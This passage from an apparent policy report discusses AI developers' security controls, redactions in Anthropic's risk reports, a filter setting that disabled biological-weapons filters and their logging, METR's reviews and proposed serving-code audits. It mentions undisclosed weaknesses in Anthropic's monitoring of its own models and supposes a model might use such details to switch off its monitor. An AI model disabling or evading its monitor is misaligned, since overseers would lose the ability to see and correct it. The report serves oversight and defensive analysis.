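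OpenAI paused frontier model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a limited, more secure way to run code and examined each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI says the new standards took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. At the model's launch two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model.

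Most of these changes are meant to keep a model from attacking other systems, so they might not stop someone with stolen credentials from changing a prompt. They still help protect the serving stack where the same network limits and access rules apply to it.

### How much developers should disclose

Anthropic redacts its roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. A list of unmonitored systems, for example, would save an intruder days of searching. According to rud.is, the August report says that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models has simple weaknesses but omits the details, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A model trained on those details might use them to switch off its monitor.

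Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how strong a control is. According to rud.is, the August report lists the same ten security controls as the February one but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which ones. Customers therefore know that Anthropic has rules for approving access to weights, but not whether those rules have important exceptions.

Customers can learn about safeguard failures from incident reports. For example, rud.is describes a setting that left Anthropic's biological-weapons filters unable to block requests from its data-labelling vendors from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting also stopped the service from logging messages the filters would have flagged, so nobody saw the usual warning signs. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found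 no evidence of concerning misuse.

A thief might make this kind of change to a live filter, though no thief was involved in this case. Other developers who read the account can check whether one of their own settings turns off both a filter and its log. None of the ten weight-security controls is designed to catch this kind of change.

Members of Congress have asked for fuller answers. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar says that the earliest of Anthropic's test incidents went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If the letter is right, OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents.

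Developers can publish a good deal without helping attackers much. Linden could disclose its rule that two people must approve every change to its prompts, the systems the rule covers, the number of emergency exceptions it made last year and what went wrong. It could keep alert thresholds, network details and unfixed gaps private. Publishing the rule lets customers hold the company to it and gives attackers little help. Gaps that will take a year to fix are harder to handle, and the best substitute for publishing them is probably review by an outsider with access to the unpublished details.

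### What outside reviewers have checked

Reviewers have examined parts of Anthropic's safety reports, but much less of its production security. For a pilot report on sabotage risks, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers one section of the February 2026 Risk Report and assesses the automation of research, not the ten security controls. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for that assessment.

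According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. The company's own reviews had apparently missed them, which shows why outside checks are useful. In April, Anthropic also acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but it did not consider them a significant safety risk for the model it was then assessing.

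Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a report only if the report covers models that cross the company's threshold for automated research and also contains significant redactions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers, can request one at other times. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the trust had not done so for the August report. Anthropic also promises a third-party review about once a year, but this checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its defences work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency of the new reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

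Commercial audits may cover more of the pipeline. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls, which usually include approval of software changes, worked over several months. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer these reports to customers under confidentiality terms. In its February report, Anthropic says only that it has "attempted to broadly align" its weight-security programme with SOC 2 and two international standards. A company chooses which systems the audit covers, so customers have to check that it includes the inference engine, prompts and filters as well as the website and billing system.

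None of the METR reviews tested whether the code on production servers matched reviewed source. An auditor could test this without publishing anything sensitive. At Linden, the auditor might pick 50 running containers at random and trace each to a signed build and an approved commit. If all 50 matched, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of Linden's containers lacked a match. A thief might have altered only one container, which the sample could miss, so the auditor should also, with Linden's permission, try to deploy an unsigned image and to change a prompt from a single account, and check whether the controls block both attempts.

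Anthropic has promised to give embedded evaluators deeper access than outside reviewers normally get, and it plans to publish a policy proposal on this access by December 15, 2026. It has also said it will work with METR on an independent review of the summer's incidents. Neither plan specifically includes an audit of serving code.
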